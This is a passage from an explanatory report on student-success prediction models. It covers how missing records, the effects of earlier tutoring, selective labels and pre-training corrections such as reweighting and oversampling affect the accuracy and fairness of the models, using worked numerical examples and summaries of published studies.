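| 3 | A | 80 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 4 | B | 70 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | B | 60 | 55 | – | 0 | 70 | 53, 46, 51 |
| 6 | B | 50 | 38 | – | 0 | 70 | 37, 42, 41 |
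| Average | | | 62 | 70 | 47 | 70 | 62 |

If the college flags scores below 45, it should flag only student 6. Filling the blanks with zero flags both students 5 and 6, and filling them with the average flags neither. Deletion removes two of B's three students from the training data and leaves the college with no way to score them.

Multiple imputation uses the complete records to estimate how scores relate to school marks. Here the best-fitting line predicts a score 10 points below the mark, which gives 50 for student 5 and 40 for student 6. The method then makes several copies of the table, filling each blank with a value drawn from the plausible range around the estimate. The analyst fits a model to each copy and averages the results. Student 6 is below the cut-off in every copy and student 5 in none. If a student had been below the cut-off in only some copies, the college would know that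 the flag depended on a guess.

Multiple imputation works only if students with blanks resemble other students with the same recorded facts. If student 5 had taken the test, scored 30 and not reported the score, multiple imputation would still have filled in about 50.

Motz and colleagues filled missing log measures with zeros. That is correct for visits to an assignment page, since a student who never opened the page made zero visits. But they also measured how long before the deadline a student first opened an assignment, and a zero there makes a student who never opened it look the same as one who opened it just as it was due.

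An analyst can add a column that shows which values were blank. Virginia's models included such a column for first-term students whose missing histories were set to zero. The model can then learn how students with blanks usually do, instead of treating the zero as a very low score. But it still treats everyone with a blank alike, so Ruth, whose marks are at her old school, could get the same risk score as students who left before handing in their forms.

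### Whether filling blanks is unfair

*Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (Anahideh, Nezami and colleagues, 2021) compared deleting incomplete records with three ways of filling in the blanks. It used a national survey of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002 to predict which of those at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. A third of the students had no answer on relations between students and teachers, and a quarter had no figure for student debt. Deleting incomplete records left 24% of White students in the training data (712 of 2,923) but only 17% of Black students (75 of 452). The same four researchers later studied the same question in *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success* (Nezami, Haghighat and colleagues, 2024).

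Filling in the blanks made the models more accurate. It also widened the gap between Black or Hispanic students and other students in the share predicted to earn a degree. Results were similar whether the researchers used averages, multiple imputation or the values of the most similar students.

This looks like evidence that filling blanks is unfair, but the two approaches were tested on different students.

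| | Incomplete records deleted | Blanks filled |
|---|---|---|
| Black / White students in the test | 19 / 175 | 114 / 727 |
| Predicted to earn a degree, Black / White | 78.9% / 82.9% | 67.5% / 82.3% |
| Earned a degree, Black / White | 68.4% / 73.1% | 54.4% / 72.4% |

The predicted gap between Black and White students grew from 4 points to 15, largely because the actual gap grew from 5 points to 18. The small gap among complete records could be due to chance, since only 19 Black students remained after deletion. Deletion had made the system look more equal by removing most of the students a college would have to use it on.

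Bhatti and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with complete data on credit, income and reoffending, then creating the blanks themselves. They trained models on the incomplete records and tested them on complete ones. Deletion was the fairest method on average, and filling the blanks with the most common value or with values from similar records was the least fair. Whether the values were missing at random made little difference.

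A likely reason is that the blanks in their data depended on people's characteristics and not directly on the outcome. Deleting incomplete records can then leave the relationship between predictor and outcome roughly intact, while filling the blanks with badly chosen values distorts it. Deletion is riskier with school records, because leaving early often causes the blanks. The researchers did not test multiple imputation, because there is no accepted way to combine fairness measures across the filled-in copies of the data it produces. Their test records had no blanks, so the experiment doesn't show how to score a student whose record is incomplete.

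Tang, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Predictive Models of Student Success with a Multiverse Analysis*, built 6,912 versions of a model that predicted whether first-year students would return to an American university. Versions that dropped incomplete records generally had a higher AUC than those that filled blanks with the most common value. But if the researchers also dropped incomplete records from the test data, the versions that dropped them may simply have had an easier test. The paper reports no fairness results for dropping records versus filling blanks.

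### Test scores that became optional

Optional admission tests are a clear case of values missing not at random, because students have a reason to withhold low scores. Suppose that, among applicants with a school mark of 80, only those who score above 70 on the test submit their scores, and that the submitted scores average 80 and the withheld ones 60. Multiple imputation would fill the blanks with scores of around 80, which is 20 points too high on average, and the college could not detect the error from its own files.

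The error could also differ between groups. For example, an applicant whose counsellor tells her to withhold a score of 60 has the blank filled in with 80. An applicant who gets no such advice submits the same score of 60 and looks riskier.

Submitted scores have faults too. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (2025) says that the SAT and ACT predict performance less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for White and Asian students. A college could leave test scores out of the model for everyone. Students would then gain no advantage by withholding them, but the model would lose any useful information they contain.

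Marking blank scores in a separate column is less reliable here than it was for Virginia's new students, because the reasons for blanks change over time. A score may be missing in 2019 because the student was admitted by an unusual route, in 2020 because the test centre had closed, and in 2023 because the student chose not to send it. A model trained on all three years would give these blanks the same weight.

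## Outcomes changed by earlier help

A college can't find out how a tutored student would have done without her tutor. Asking her won't settle it, though asking can sometimes fill in a blank field. Even when her pass is recorded correctly, a model trained on it can underestimate the risk that later students without tutors will fail.

### Two outcomes for every student

Researchers who study the effects of help consider two possible outcomes for each student, one without help and one with it. Ruth, for example, might graduate late without a tutor and on time with one. Only one outcome happens, so no record can contain both.

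Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 students. In both groups, 50% would fail a course without tutoring and 30% would fail with it. Last year, 80% of A's students had a tutor, but only 20% of B's did.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a tutor | 800 | 200 |
| Tutored students who failed | 240 | 60 |
| Other students who failed | 100 | 400 |
| Recorded failure rate | 34% | 46% |

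If the model has any predictor that separates the groups, such as which school a student attends, it will predict a risk 12 points higher for B's students. Every record is accurate, but the model has learned a difference in past support, since students in A and B are equally likely to fail under the same conditions.

As before, write *r* for the risk without help and *s* for the risk with it, and let *h* be the share of a group that got help. The recorded rate is then

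*r* − *h*(*r* − *s*).

When *r* and *s* are the same in both groups, the false gap equals the difference between the groups in the share of students helped, multiplied by the effect of the help. Here, that is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points.

If a flag brings tutoring, this error harms A's students, because B's students get priority over them despite having the same need. The harm would be greater if A's students lost their school's tutors, because half of them would then fail while the model still predicted 34%. New help causes the opposite error, in which scores overestimate risk because they ignore a recent reform. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls these scores "zombie predictions".

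Earlier help also distorts fairness checks. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a class in which tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get it, and everyone with a tutor passes the exam. Suppose the class has 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without a tutor, and 20 of those 40 boys get one. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags 40 boys and 40 girls. All the flagged girls fail, but 20 of the flagged boys pass, so the false-alarm rate is 25% for boys (20 of the 80 who pass) and zero for girls. An auditor would conclude that the model is unfair to boys, although the only boys counted as false alarms are those who would have failed without a tutor. The same thing happens if girls get tutoring too but it helps only boys.

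### Who gets help next

The false 12-point gap can shrink or grow, depending on who gets help in the next round. Suppose the district again has 1,000 tutoring places for the 2,000 students and their risks have not changed.

| How the district fills the places | Tutored in A | Tutored in B | Next recorded rate in A | Next recorded rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk first | 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 30% |
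| In proportion to predicted risk | 425 | 575 | 41.5% | 38.5% |
| As last year, ignoring the model | 800 | 200 | 34% | 46% |
| Lowest predicted risk first | 1,000 | 0 | 30% | 50% |

Filling the tutoring places by highest risk reverses the gap and widens it to 20 points. A model trained only on the new records would then assign all the tutoring to A, and the gap would keep reversing. Dividing the places in proportion to predicted risk cuts the gap to 3 points, then to less than 1 point in the next round.

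A college might follow the last policy when choosing students for an honours programme with small classes and its own advisers, though the policy seems perverse for tutoring. Under this policy, the gap grows to 20 points and stays there because B's students never get the support that would lower their recorded failure rate.

Real swings would be slower and smaller, because models are usually trained on several years of records and schools only partly follow the scores. Perdomo and colleagues explain that Wisconsin's eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The state's scores date from 2013–14, so earlier versions of the system had scored three of those five cohorts. Nevada's feedback loop is faster, because a school can lose money for a student within a year if extra help lifts that student out of the lowest fifth.

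### Students with no outcome at all

Past decisions can also determine whether an outcome exists. If a college wants to predict who would pass calculus, it has marks only for students it allowed into calculus. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from the effect of help. Tutoring changes the mark a student gets, but a student kept out of calculus gets no calculus mark at all. If Mia Townsend had stayed out of advanced courses when her Wisconsin counsellor declined to recommend her, a model would have had no marks from her in those courses to learn from.

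Selective labels can make the group held to a stricter admission standard look better. Suppose 100 students in group A and 100 in group B have the same placement score. In each group, 40 students are well prepared and have an 80% chance of passing calculus, while the other 60 have a 50% chance. Teachers can tell who is well prepared, but the college doesn't record it. The teachers admit only the 40 well-prepared students from A, but admit 80 from B, including all 40 who are well prepared.

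The recorded pass rate is 80% in A and 65% in B, although 62% of each group would pass if the college admitted everyone. A model given each student's group will rank A's students ahead of B's, and will greatly overestimate the chances of passing for the 60 students whom A's teachers turned away. Adding more records of admitted students won't correct this.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the people deciding used only recorded facts. If a college has never admitted anyone with a placement score below 40, its data include no such students to give extra weight.

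*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) suggests using differences between decision-makers. A lenient teacher's class would then serve as evidence about students whom a stricter teacher would have turned away. This works only if the two teachers have similar applicants, and the paper calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

### Flags that lower expectations

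A flag might also make the outcome worse. If it leads a teacher to expect less of a student, as the stigma argument holds, and the student then fails, the failure will look like a correct prediction in the next set of training data.

Suppose students with a certain record have a 26% risk of failing if nobody flags them, being flagged raises that risk by 6 percentage points, and the cut-off for a flag is 30%. If a model flags them once, 32% fail, so the next model, trained on those results, scores them at 32% and flags them again. If no model had ever flagged them, 26% would fail and they would stay below the cut-off. The scores would match the records in both cases. Repeated flagging would not keep raising the risk unless teachers reacted more strongly to higher scores.

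There is little evidence that early-warning systems create self-fulfilling prophecies. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026) warns of this danger but gives no case of it. In *Lost in Translation*, a senior director told interviewers that "deficit-minded" labels can demotivate students, but this is an informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

Wisconsin provides some evidence against a large harm from the labels. The estimated effect of a red label on graduation, compared with a yellow one, was positive but uncertain, and that comparison would have missed any harm the two labels share. Perdomo and colleagues also compared students on either side of the line between green and yellow. The yellow label was associated with a graduation rate 2.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.1. So a yellow label probably didn't do serious harm either,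 at least to students near the line.

Flags can lower adults' expectations of students only if the adults believe them, and some don't. EdSurge's *Gates Foundation's College Advising Initiative Had Little Impact on Students* (2019) reports that advisers at one community college told evaluators their software had flagged students with high marks who were close to graduating. Perdomo and colleagues argue that a flag should bring help that proves it wrong, making it a "self-negating prophecy".

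### What the trials found

How much earlier flags distort the records depends on how much they change outcomes, and comparing students afterwards is a poor way to measure this. Purdue University reported better retention among students whose courses used its warning system, Course Signals. Dutta recounts that critics replied that students who stay longer take more courses, and so are more likely to have taken several with the system, a problem that randomised trials avoid.

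In the trial mentioned earlier, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (*Getting students on track for graduation*, 2017) randomly assigned 37 of 73 Midwestern high schools to adopt an early-warning system and the other 36 to wait a year. They compared 37,671 students in their first two years of high school.

| After one year | Schools with the system | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% |
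| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate in four years | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. Their cause is unclear, because nearly all the schools followed little of the programme, and they offered no more interventions than the other schools.

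A 5-point effect is large enough to matter for a model that predicts course failure. If an analyst pooled both kinds of school and included the school as a predictor, students at schools without the system would look about 5 points riskier than equally prepared students at schools with it. The system would also have changed the model's inputs, because absences are a common predictor. It might affect a model that predicts on-time graduation much less, because the share of students short of credits didn't change, but the trial did not follow students to graduation.

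The second large school trial was less encouraging. *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention* (Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a half-time staff member who organised help for flagged ninth graders, in a sample of 41 high schools. It found no significant effect on either of the main outcomes named in advance, attendance and the share of course credits earned.

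Davis and Mac Iver (2022) found in *Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* that the odds of chronic absence were about a fifth lower in schools with the extra staff member. But the schools' average rates were almost identical, at 16.5% and 16.6%, so this result depends on the adjustments for students' backgrounds and earlier attendance. The comparison schools could also see the state's early-warning data, so the trial is better evidence about adding a staff member than about having flags.

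*Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention* reports that a pilot programme in Guatemala reduced dropout between primary and lower secondary school in a trial in 4,000 schools. Nearly 40% of sixth graders there leave before finishing ninth grade. With so many students leaving at one point, there may have been more dropout for warnings to prevent.

College trials have mostly found little benefit. At a large Dutch university, *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* found that giving counsellors risk information did not reduce first-year dropout, although the system predicted it accurately. The American MAAPS trial gave low-income and first-generation students at 11 universities a dedicated adviser, a degree plan and alerts when they went off track. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial of the Monitoring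 Advising Analytics* reports that the programme, tested on 10,946 students, had no effect on persistence or degree completion after four years.

The exception is Georgia State University, one of the 11. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a 7-point rise in graduation there after six years. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant gain at one or more of the 11 universities. But Georgia State had devised the programme, so it's plausible that it worked better there. The gain still can't be credited to alerts alone, because advisers there also identified students to support through ordinary meetings (*Discretion in the Loop*, 2025).

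Flags alone therefore probably distort graduation labels only a little, but other support can distort them more. *Does intensive coaching reduce school dropout?*, by van der Steeg, van Elk and Webbink, reports a Dutch experiment in vocational education in which a year of intensive individual coaching cut early school leaving from 17% to 10%. If 80% of one group and 20% of another had such coaching, the coaching alone would create a misleading gap of about 4 percentage points (0.6 × 7) between their dropout rates.

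In Virginia, pass rates differed by 6.6 points between the White and Black students whom the course model scored lowest. Help that raised pass rates by 7 points could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of the White students got it and almost none of the Black students did.

### Estimating the risk without help

The simplest remedy is to record who was helped, how and when. Wisconsin never did this systematically, and the Ontario college left interventions out of its records. If the district in the first example knew that tutoring lowers the risk by 20 points, it could add the effect back to A's recorded rate: 34 + 0.8 × 20 = 50%. This assumes that tutoring works equally well for everyone and that the records include all the help that matters, but teachers rarely log informal help, such as explaining fractions after class.

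An analyst who doesn't know how much the help changed outcomes can train the model only on students who got none, then use it to score everyone. In the example, 50% of the untutored students in each group failed, so the false gap disappears. Coston and colleagues describe the assumptions behind this method.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the records contain every fact that influenced both who got help and how students would have done without it. Suppose 100 students have identical records, but a counsellor knows that 50 of them have trouble at home. Without help, 70% of those 50 would fail, compared with 30% of the others, so their average risk is 50%. The counsellor helps 40 of the students with trouble at home and 10 of the others. Among the 50 students left without help, 19 fail, so the model estimates the risk at 38% instead of 50%, and no one could detect the error from the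 data alone.

Every kind of student must also have had some chance of going without help. If a school tutors everyone who fails three courses, it has no data on how such students do without tutoring. Helping one student must also not affect another's outcome. Tutoring a disruptive boy could violate this condition if it lets the rest of his class concentrate.

Coston and colleagues tried the method on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the "help" was an investigation. They trained a standard model on all calls and another model only on calls the county had not investigated. Both predicted whether someone would call about the child again within six months. The standard model looked better when checked against the recorded outcomes. But if the county had used it to choose half the calls for investigation, the county would have missed nearly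 half of the children it later placed outside their homes. With the other model, it would have caught 73% of them.

The standard model predicted fairly low risk for these cases because investigations had made them safer. Adding a column for whether someone got help may not solve the problem, since it did not in the researchers' simulated data. They also found that methods for making a model fairer on recorded outcomes could make it less fair on the outcomes people would have had without help.

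Random assignment removes the need to know why some students got help. The hypothetical district could tutor everyone with a score above 0.33 and draw lots for the remaining places among students between 0.27 and 0.33. It would tutor as many students as before, and the losers of the draw would have had nearly the same claim to a place as the winners. The district could then estimate the risk without tutoring from the losers' results, and the effect of tutoring from the difference between losers and winners. The comparison would be valid only if staff followed the draw and the losers did not get the same tutoring elsewhere. The results would apply only to students near the cut-off, who may gain more or less from tutoring than those at the highest risk.

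A single district would struggle to learn much this way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 25%, it would need about 1,250 students with tutoring and 1,250 without. If 200 students a year had scores in the lottery range, that would take more than 12 years, so districts would need to pool their results. Districts could also compare students just above and below a fixed cut-off, as Perdomo and colleagues did, without a lottery. This comparison assumes that students' prospects change smoothly with their scores and that nothing else changes at the cut-off. It also requires many students near the cut-off, and even Wisconsin's statewide records had too few for a clear answer.

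## Correcting the data before training

A lottery for tutoring places gives a district new evidence slowly. Most remedies for unfair data are quicker because an analyst can apply them to existing records before training a model. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) lists several, including giving some records more weight, changing labels, and dropping or transforming predictors. Other remedies improve the records themselves.

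| Remedy | Fault it can repair | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another outcome | The label is a poor proxy for need | The school has a record that is closer to need |
| Correct outcome records | Label error | Somebody can find out what happened to each student |
| Collect new predictors | Short histories and noisy predictors | The new facts explain why students with the same score have different outcomes |
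| Reweight by group and outcome | A false gap in recorded outcomes | The groups' true base rates are equal |
| Repeat, discard or invent records | Too few records of a group whose predictors work differently | The records on file resemble the missing ones |
| Alter predictors to hide group membership | Differential measurement error | The true values are spread alike in every group |
| Include race | Different outcomes among students with the same recorded facts | The recorded outcomes are true |
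| Remove race | A model that repeats racial bias in the labels | Other predictors don't carry the same information |

The first three remedies add information, and the rest rearrange or remove it. The table omits earlier help because correcting for it requires records of which students got it.

### Reweighting the hypothetical district

A widely used formula for reweighting, by the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders, bases each record's weight on the student's group and outcome:

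*w* = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

The numerator is the share of students who would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated. The denominator is the share who actually have it. In the hypothetical district, half the students are in each group and 80% of all students graduated on time.

| | Students | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, graduated | 900 | 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 = 0.89 | 800 |
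| A, did not graduate | 100 | 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.05 = 2.0 | 200 |
| B, graduated | 700 | 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.35 = 1.14 | 800 |
| B, did not graduate | 300 | 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.15 = 0.67 | 200 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 20%. The formula treats the gap in outcomes as an artefact to remove, whatever caused it.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows how reweighting affects a logistic regression, a common model that converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. If the model includes each student's group and fits the data well, reweighting multiplies the predicted odds of a bad outcome by the same factor for everyone in a group. That factor is the weight on the group's non-graduates divided by the weight on its graduates, which is 2.25 for group A and 0.58 for group B.

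Ruth's 35% risk corresponds to odds of 0.54. Multiplying those odds by 0.58 gives 0.31, or a risk of 24%, so she falls below the 30% cut-off and loses her flag. A student in A whose real risk is also 35% would get a score of 55%. At the old cut-off, the district would flag students in A whose real risk is 16% or more, but students in B only at 42% or more.

Someone who accepts the stigma argument might welcome this, because fewer of B's graduates would get a false alarm. Under the support argument, it is a serious fault, because B's students would need to be at much higher risk to get the same help. *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* similarly warns that predictions from models adjusted for fairness may not reach the people they were meant for.

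### A small group with a high base rate

Ionescu and colleagues, who work in health care, tested the reweighting formula on 3,000 simulated datasets of 10,000 records each. In one version, a fifth of the people belonged to a group with a base rate of 13.5%, and the rest had a base rate of 10%. Reweighting raised the smaller group's miss rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members.

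The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, an improvement by the usual measure. But about three-quarters of the narrowing came from a rise in the small group's miss rate, which had started lower. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a district that checked only accuracy would not notice the change.

Small groups lose more because the large group mostly determines the overall base rate. If B had only 200 of the district's 2,000 students, with the same base rates as before, the overall rate would be 12% and reweighting would cut Ruth's score from 35% to 15%. In the simulations, the group with the higher base rate lost 6.1 points when it was the minority and 2.0 when it was the majority.

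These simulations flagged only people with an estimated risk above 50%, and the other predictors were unrelated to group. The effect could differ in a segregated state like Wisconsin, where school data reveal a lot about race, particularly if the model did not include race. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain for schools, but if the records are right, the formula determines its direction. Ionescu and colleagues instead suggest testing a separate cut-off for each group, a correction made after training.

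### When part of the gap is false

Reweighting can help when the records are wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors screen for less often among women from ethnic minorities. Missing diagnoses can make these women look healthier as a group than they are, and reweighting would raise their risk scores towards the true level.

Schools that hide dropouts, as some in Houston did, could create a similar case. If A and B both have a true dropout rate of 20%, but hidden dropouts lower B's recorded rate to 10%, reweighting makes both rates 15%. This removes the false gap but leaves both rates too low.

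In Wisconsin and Virginia, however, the records show worse outcomes for Black students than for White students, so reweighting would lower Black students' risk scores. Whether this makes the scores more accurate depends on how much of the gap is real. The hypothetical district's records show a 20-point gap, which reweighting treats as zero. Zero is closer than 20 to the true gap only if the true gap is below 10 points. If A's records are right, more than 100 of B's 300 recorded non-graduates would have to have graduated on time, which means the records would be wrong for more than one in eight of B's true graduates.

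Biased marking alone probably could not produce that many errors, but lost transfers could in a group whose families move often. For most groups, though, equalising the recorded rates would probably increase the real error. The district could then report a smaller gap in measured error rates even though more of B's real non-graduates went without help.

Reweighting does not correct false labels, even when two groups' true dropout rates are equal. In the earlier example of students who transferred, both groups had 200 real dropouts, but the district also recorded 80 students in group B who had completed school as dropouts. The formula gives all 280 of B's recorded dropouts a weight of 0.86, so the 80 false ones still count as 69 dropouts, while the 200 real ones count as only 171. A model that uses changes of address as a predictor will still predict that students who move are likely to drop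 out.

Checking the labels is a better place to start than reweighting, because each corrected label would improve both the training data and any later audit. A clerk who spent ten minutes on each of the 280 students could check them all in about 47 hours, though not everyone would answer.

### Copied and invented records

Balancing the training data can mean balancing groups, so that it has as many women as men, or balancing outcomes, so that it has as many dropouts as graduates. *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (2024) describes three ways to balance outcomes, which also work for groups. Undersampling discards some records from the larger class, oversampling repeats records from the smaller one, and synthetic generation creates artificial records for the smaller one.

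SMOTE, the most popular way of inventing records, creates a new student whose values fall between those of two similar students. If one dropout had 12 absences and an average mark of 50, and another had 20 absences and a mark of 58, SMOTE might add a dropout with 16 absences and a mark of 54. This assumes that a real student with those values would also have dropped out. If one of the two original labels was false, the error is carried over to the invented student.

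Oversampling, or repeating a group's records, can exaggerate patterns in that group. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) attributes this partly to reliance on a few repeated examples. If a college repeats the records of five Indigenous students until each appears 20 times, it has 100 rows but only five people's experience. If three of the five failed because of one bad instructor, the model may learn that students like them usually fail.

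Balancing outcomes also makes scores overstate risk. If the hypothetical district repeated its non-graduates until they made up half the table instead of a fifth, a logistic regression would multiply every student's predicted odds of not graduating by four. A student with a real risk of 10% would get a score of 31% and be flagged. The order of the students would barely change, so a district that noticed the problem could fix it by raising the cut-off.

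The most favourable evidence for balancing groups comes from Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*. They used 11 techniques to balance men and women in the training data for three tasks. For each sex, they drew a curve showing how many cases the model caught at each false-alarm rate, then measured the area between the two curves. The smaller the area, the closer the model comes to ranking men and women equally well.

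| Task | Records | Techniques that reduced the area | Area before and after the best technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout from online courses in China | 180,785 enrolments | 9 of 11 | 0.042, 0.019 |
| Passing a course at Britain's Open University | 24,806 enrolments | 8 of 11 | 0.041, 0.018 |
| Finding forum posts about course content at Monash University | 3,703 posts | 4 of 11 | 0.068, 0.055 |

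Oversampling often improved accuracy too, mainly for whichever sex the original model had ranked less accurately. Sha and colleagues conclude that making a model fairer need not make it less accurate. But seven of the techniques widened the gap in the forum task, and a different technique performed best each time, so a college could not know in advance which to use.

In Virginia, by contrast, balancing by race barely changed the course model's gap. The two results are compatible because Sha and colleagues measured how well a model ranks students within each group, while Bird and colleagues compared the success rates of Black and White students with the same risk score. Balancing can help a model rank women more accurately without correcting scores that are too high or too low for women overall.

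Later work has been less encouraging. Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025), in *Balancing Act*, predicted which of 215 students in seven Indiana high schools would score below 3 out of 5 on an Advanced Placement statistics exam. They report that balancing the data did not always reduce bias. Only about 25 students were neither White nor Asian, so the study provides little evidence about the size of any racial bias. The education writer Stephen Downes describes research on three courses in which no model was consistently fair. The researchers warned that attributing unfairness to unequal group sizes can let it persist after the groups are made equal in size.

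### Making the groups look alike

A third approach changes the predictors so that they no longer reveal a student's group. One common version, the disparate impact remover, adjusts each predictor so that its values are distributed similarly in every group. A simple way to do this is to rank the students within each group and give the same value to students with the same rank.

In an earlier example, a register showed that students in group A missed an average of 8 days and students in group B missed 12. The adjustment would move both averages to 10. If everyone really missed 10 days and the register was wrong, this corrects the error. If the register was right, the adjustment removes two real absences from the record of a typical student in B and adds two false ones to the record of a typical student in A. The school also needs to know each new student's group to make the adjustment, so it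 still uses race even though the model doesn't receive it.

Lin and Stinar's *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* compared this method with reweighting, SMOTE and Fair-SMOTE, which balances groups as well as outcomes. It used four small data sets and looked only at gender. The table gives results for a mathematics course with 395 students and for the end-of-term grades of 145 students in higher education. "Gap" is the difference between the shares of men and women the model predicted would pass.

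| | Mathematics: gap | Mathematics: AUC | Higher education: gap | Higher education: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 27 points | 0.58 | 3 points | 0.77 |
| Reweighting | 4 points | 0.61 | 4 points | 0.60 |
| SMOTE | 32 points | 0.63 | 23 points | 0.51 |
| Fair-SMOTE | 24 points | 0.64 | 3 points | 0.53 |
| Altered predictors | 2 points | 0.44 | 5 points | 0.79 |

Altering the predictors almost closed the gap in mathematics, but the AUC fell to 0.44, which is worse than guessing, and flagging students at random would also close the gap. Reweighting did well in mathematics, where the original model had greatly exaggerated the difference between men and women. Men's actual pass rate was only 7 percentage points higher than women's. In the higher-education data, it was 22 points higher, and the original model's gap of 3 points already understated that difference.

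With so few students, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Lin and Stinar found no relationship between how much a method changed the data and how much fairer the predictions became. They also warn that altered records may represent students inaccurately, which would matter to a parent asking why the system flagged her son.

### Four remedies on one national survey

Gándara and colleagues compared correcting the data before training with changing the training procedure. Their data came from a national survey of 15,244 people who were in tenth grade in 2002. They used 27 predictors, such as grades, family background and features of the high school, to predict which of those who attended four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high-school graduation.

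They fitted four types of model: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a support vector machine (which finds the best boundary between two classes). They trained each model on 80% of the records, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 30 random splits. The models were right about 77% of the time. The table shows the random forest's errors. Its false discovery rates are calculated from the other figures.

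| Group | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | 34% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | 26% |
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | 47% |
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | 37% |

In the best-known finding, among students who earned a degree, the model wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic and 19% of Black students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. The American Educational Research Association's press release, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), gives the 19% figure for Black students without stating that it covers only those who earned a degree.

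The differences in miss rates are much larger and go in the opposite direction. Among students who did not finish, the model missed about two-thirds of White students but only a third of Black students. If a college used these predictions to refuse admission, the false alarms would harm Black and Hispanic applicants most. If it used them to offer tutoring, many White and Asian students who needed it would get none. In their Brookings account of the work, the researchers acknowledge this second problem and add that the college would spend money on students who didn't need help.

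The main results also exclude everyone with a missing answer. When Anahideh and colleagues did this with the same survey, they lost most of the Black students. Gándara and colleagues found that error rates varied more between random splits of the data for minority groups than for White students, so the two-point gap between Hispanic and Black students may be due to chance.

They then tried four remedies on the random forest, treating White and Asian students as one group and everyone else as another.

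Reweighting did little to reduce the disparities in the random forest's predictions. The researchers infer that a shortage of successful minority students in the training data is not a main cause of the disparities, which agrees with the Virginia findings. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because reweighting worked better with the logistic regression and the support vector machine, so the random forest may simply respond less to weights.

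Altering the predictors did more, especially for Black students, and reduced the false-alarm gap between White students and the other groups. It only partly corrected the model's tendency to favour Asian students. A method that puts White and Asian students in one group is not designed to reduce differences between them.

Changing the training procedure reduced disparities the most. One method, exponentiated gradient reduction, fits the model repeatedly, changing how much each training record counts until the groups' results come closer to a chosen fairness rule. It reduced the disparities for Black and Hispanic students on all four of the study's fairness measures. The other, a meta-fair classifier, takes fairness rules as inputs and searches for the most accurate model that satisfies them. It reduced the gaps in error rates, but not the gap in how many students from each group the model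 predicted would graduate.

According to Brookings, changes of this kind cut false alarms among Hispanic graduates from 21% to about 2%. A college would also need to know the new miss rate, because a model can avoid nearly all false alarms by flagging hardly anyone. The meta-fair classifier also raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. A fairness rule normally restricts a model in a way that reduces its accuracy somewhat, so other researchers should repeat this result before colleges rely on it.

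Cheng and colleagues describe a model that Hu and Rangwala built on ten years of records from George Mason University. Training penalised the model if changing a student's recorded group changed the prediction. This reduced bias while keeping the model fairly accurate, but false labels could undo the gain, as with any fairness rule. None of the four remedies that Gándara and colleagues tried removed the disparities completely.

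### Including or removing race

The first argument for removing race is about dignity. A Black first-year student has no college record yet, so raising her predicted risk because earlier Black students left means judging her by what other people did. The students in Wisconsin who objected to the use of race made a similar complaint. One could also argue that a student who reached college despite more obstacles than her classmates may be more likely to persist than her group's history suggests.

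Defenders of including race reply that today's students still face obstacles reflected in the same history, and that a predictor such as a test score can mean different things in different groups. Some also argue that leaving race out is a "colorblind" policy that preserves existing inequalities.

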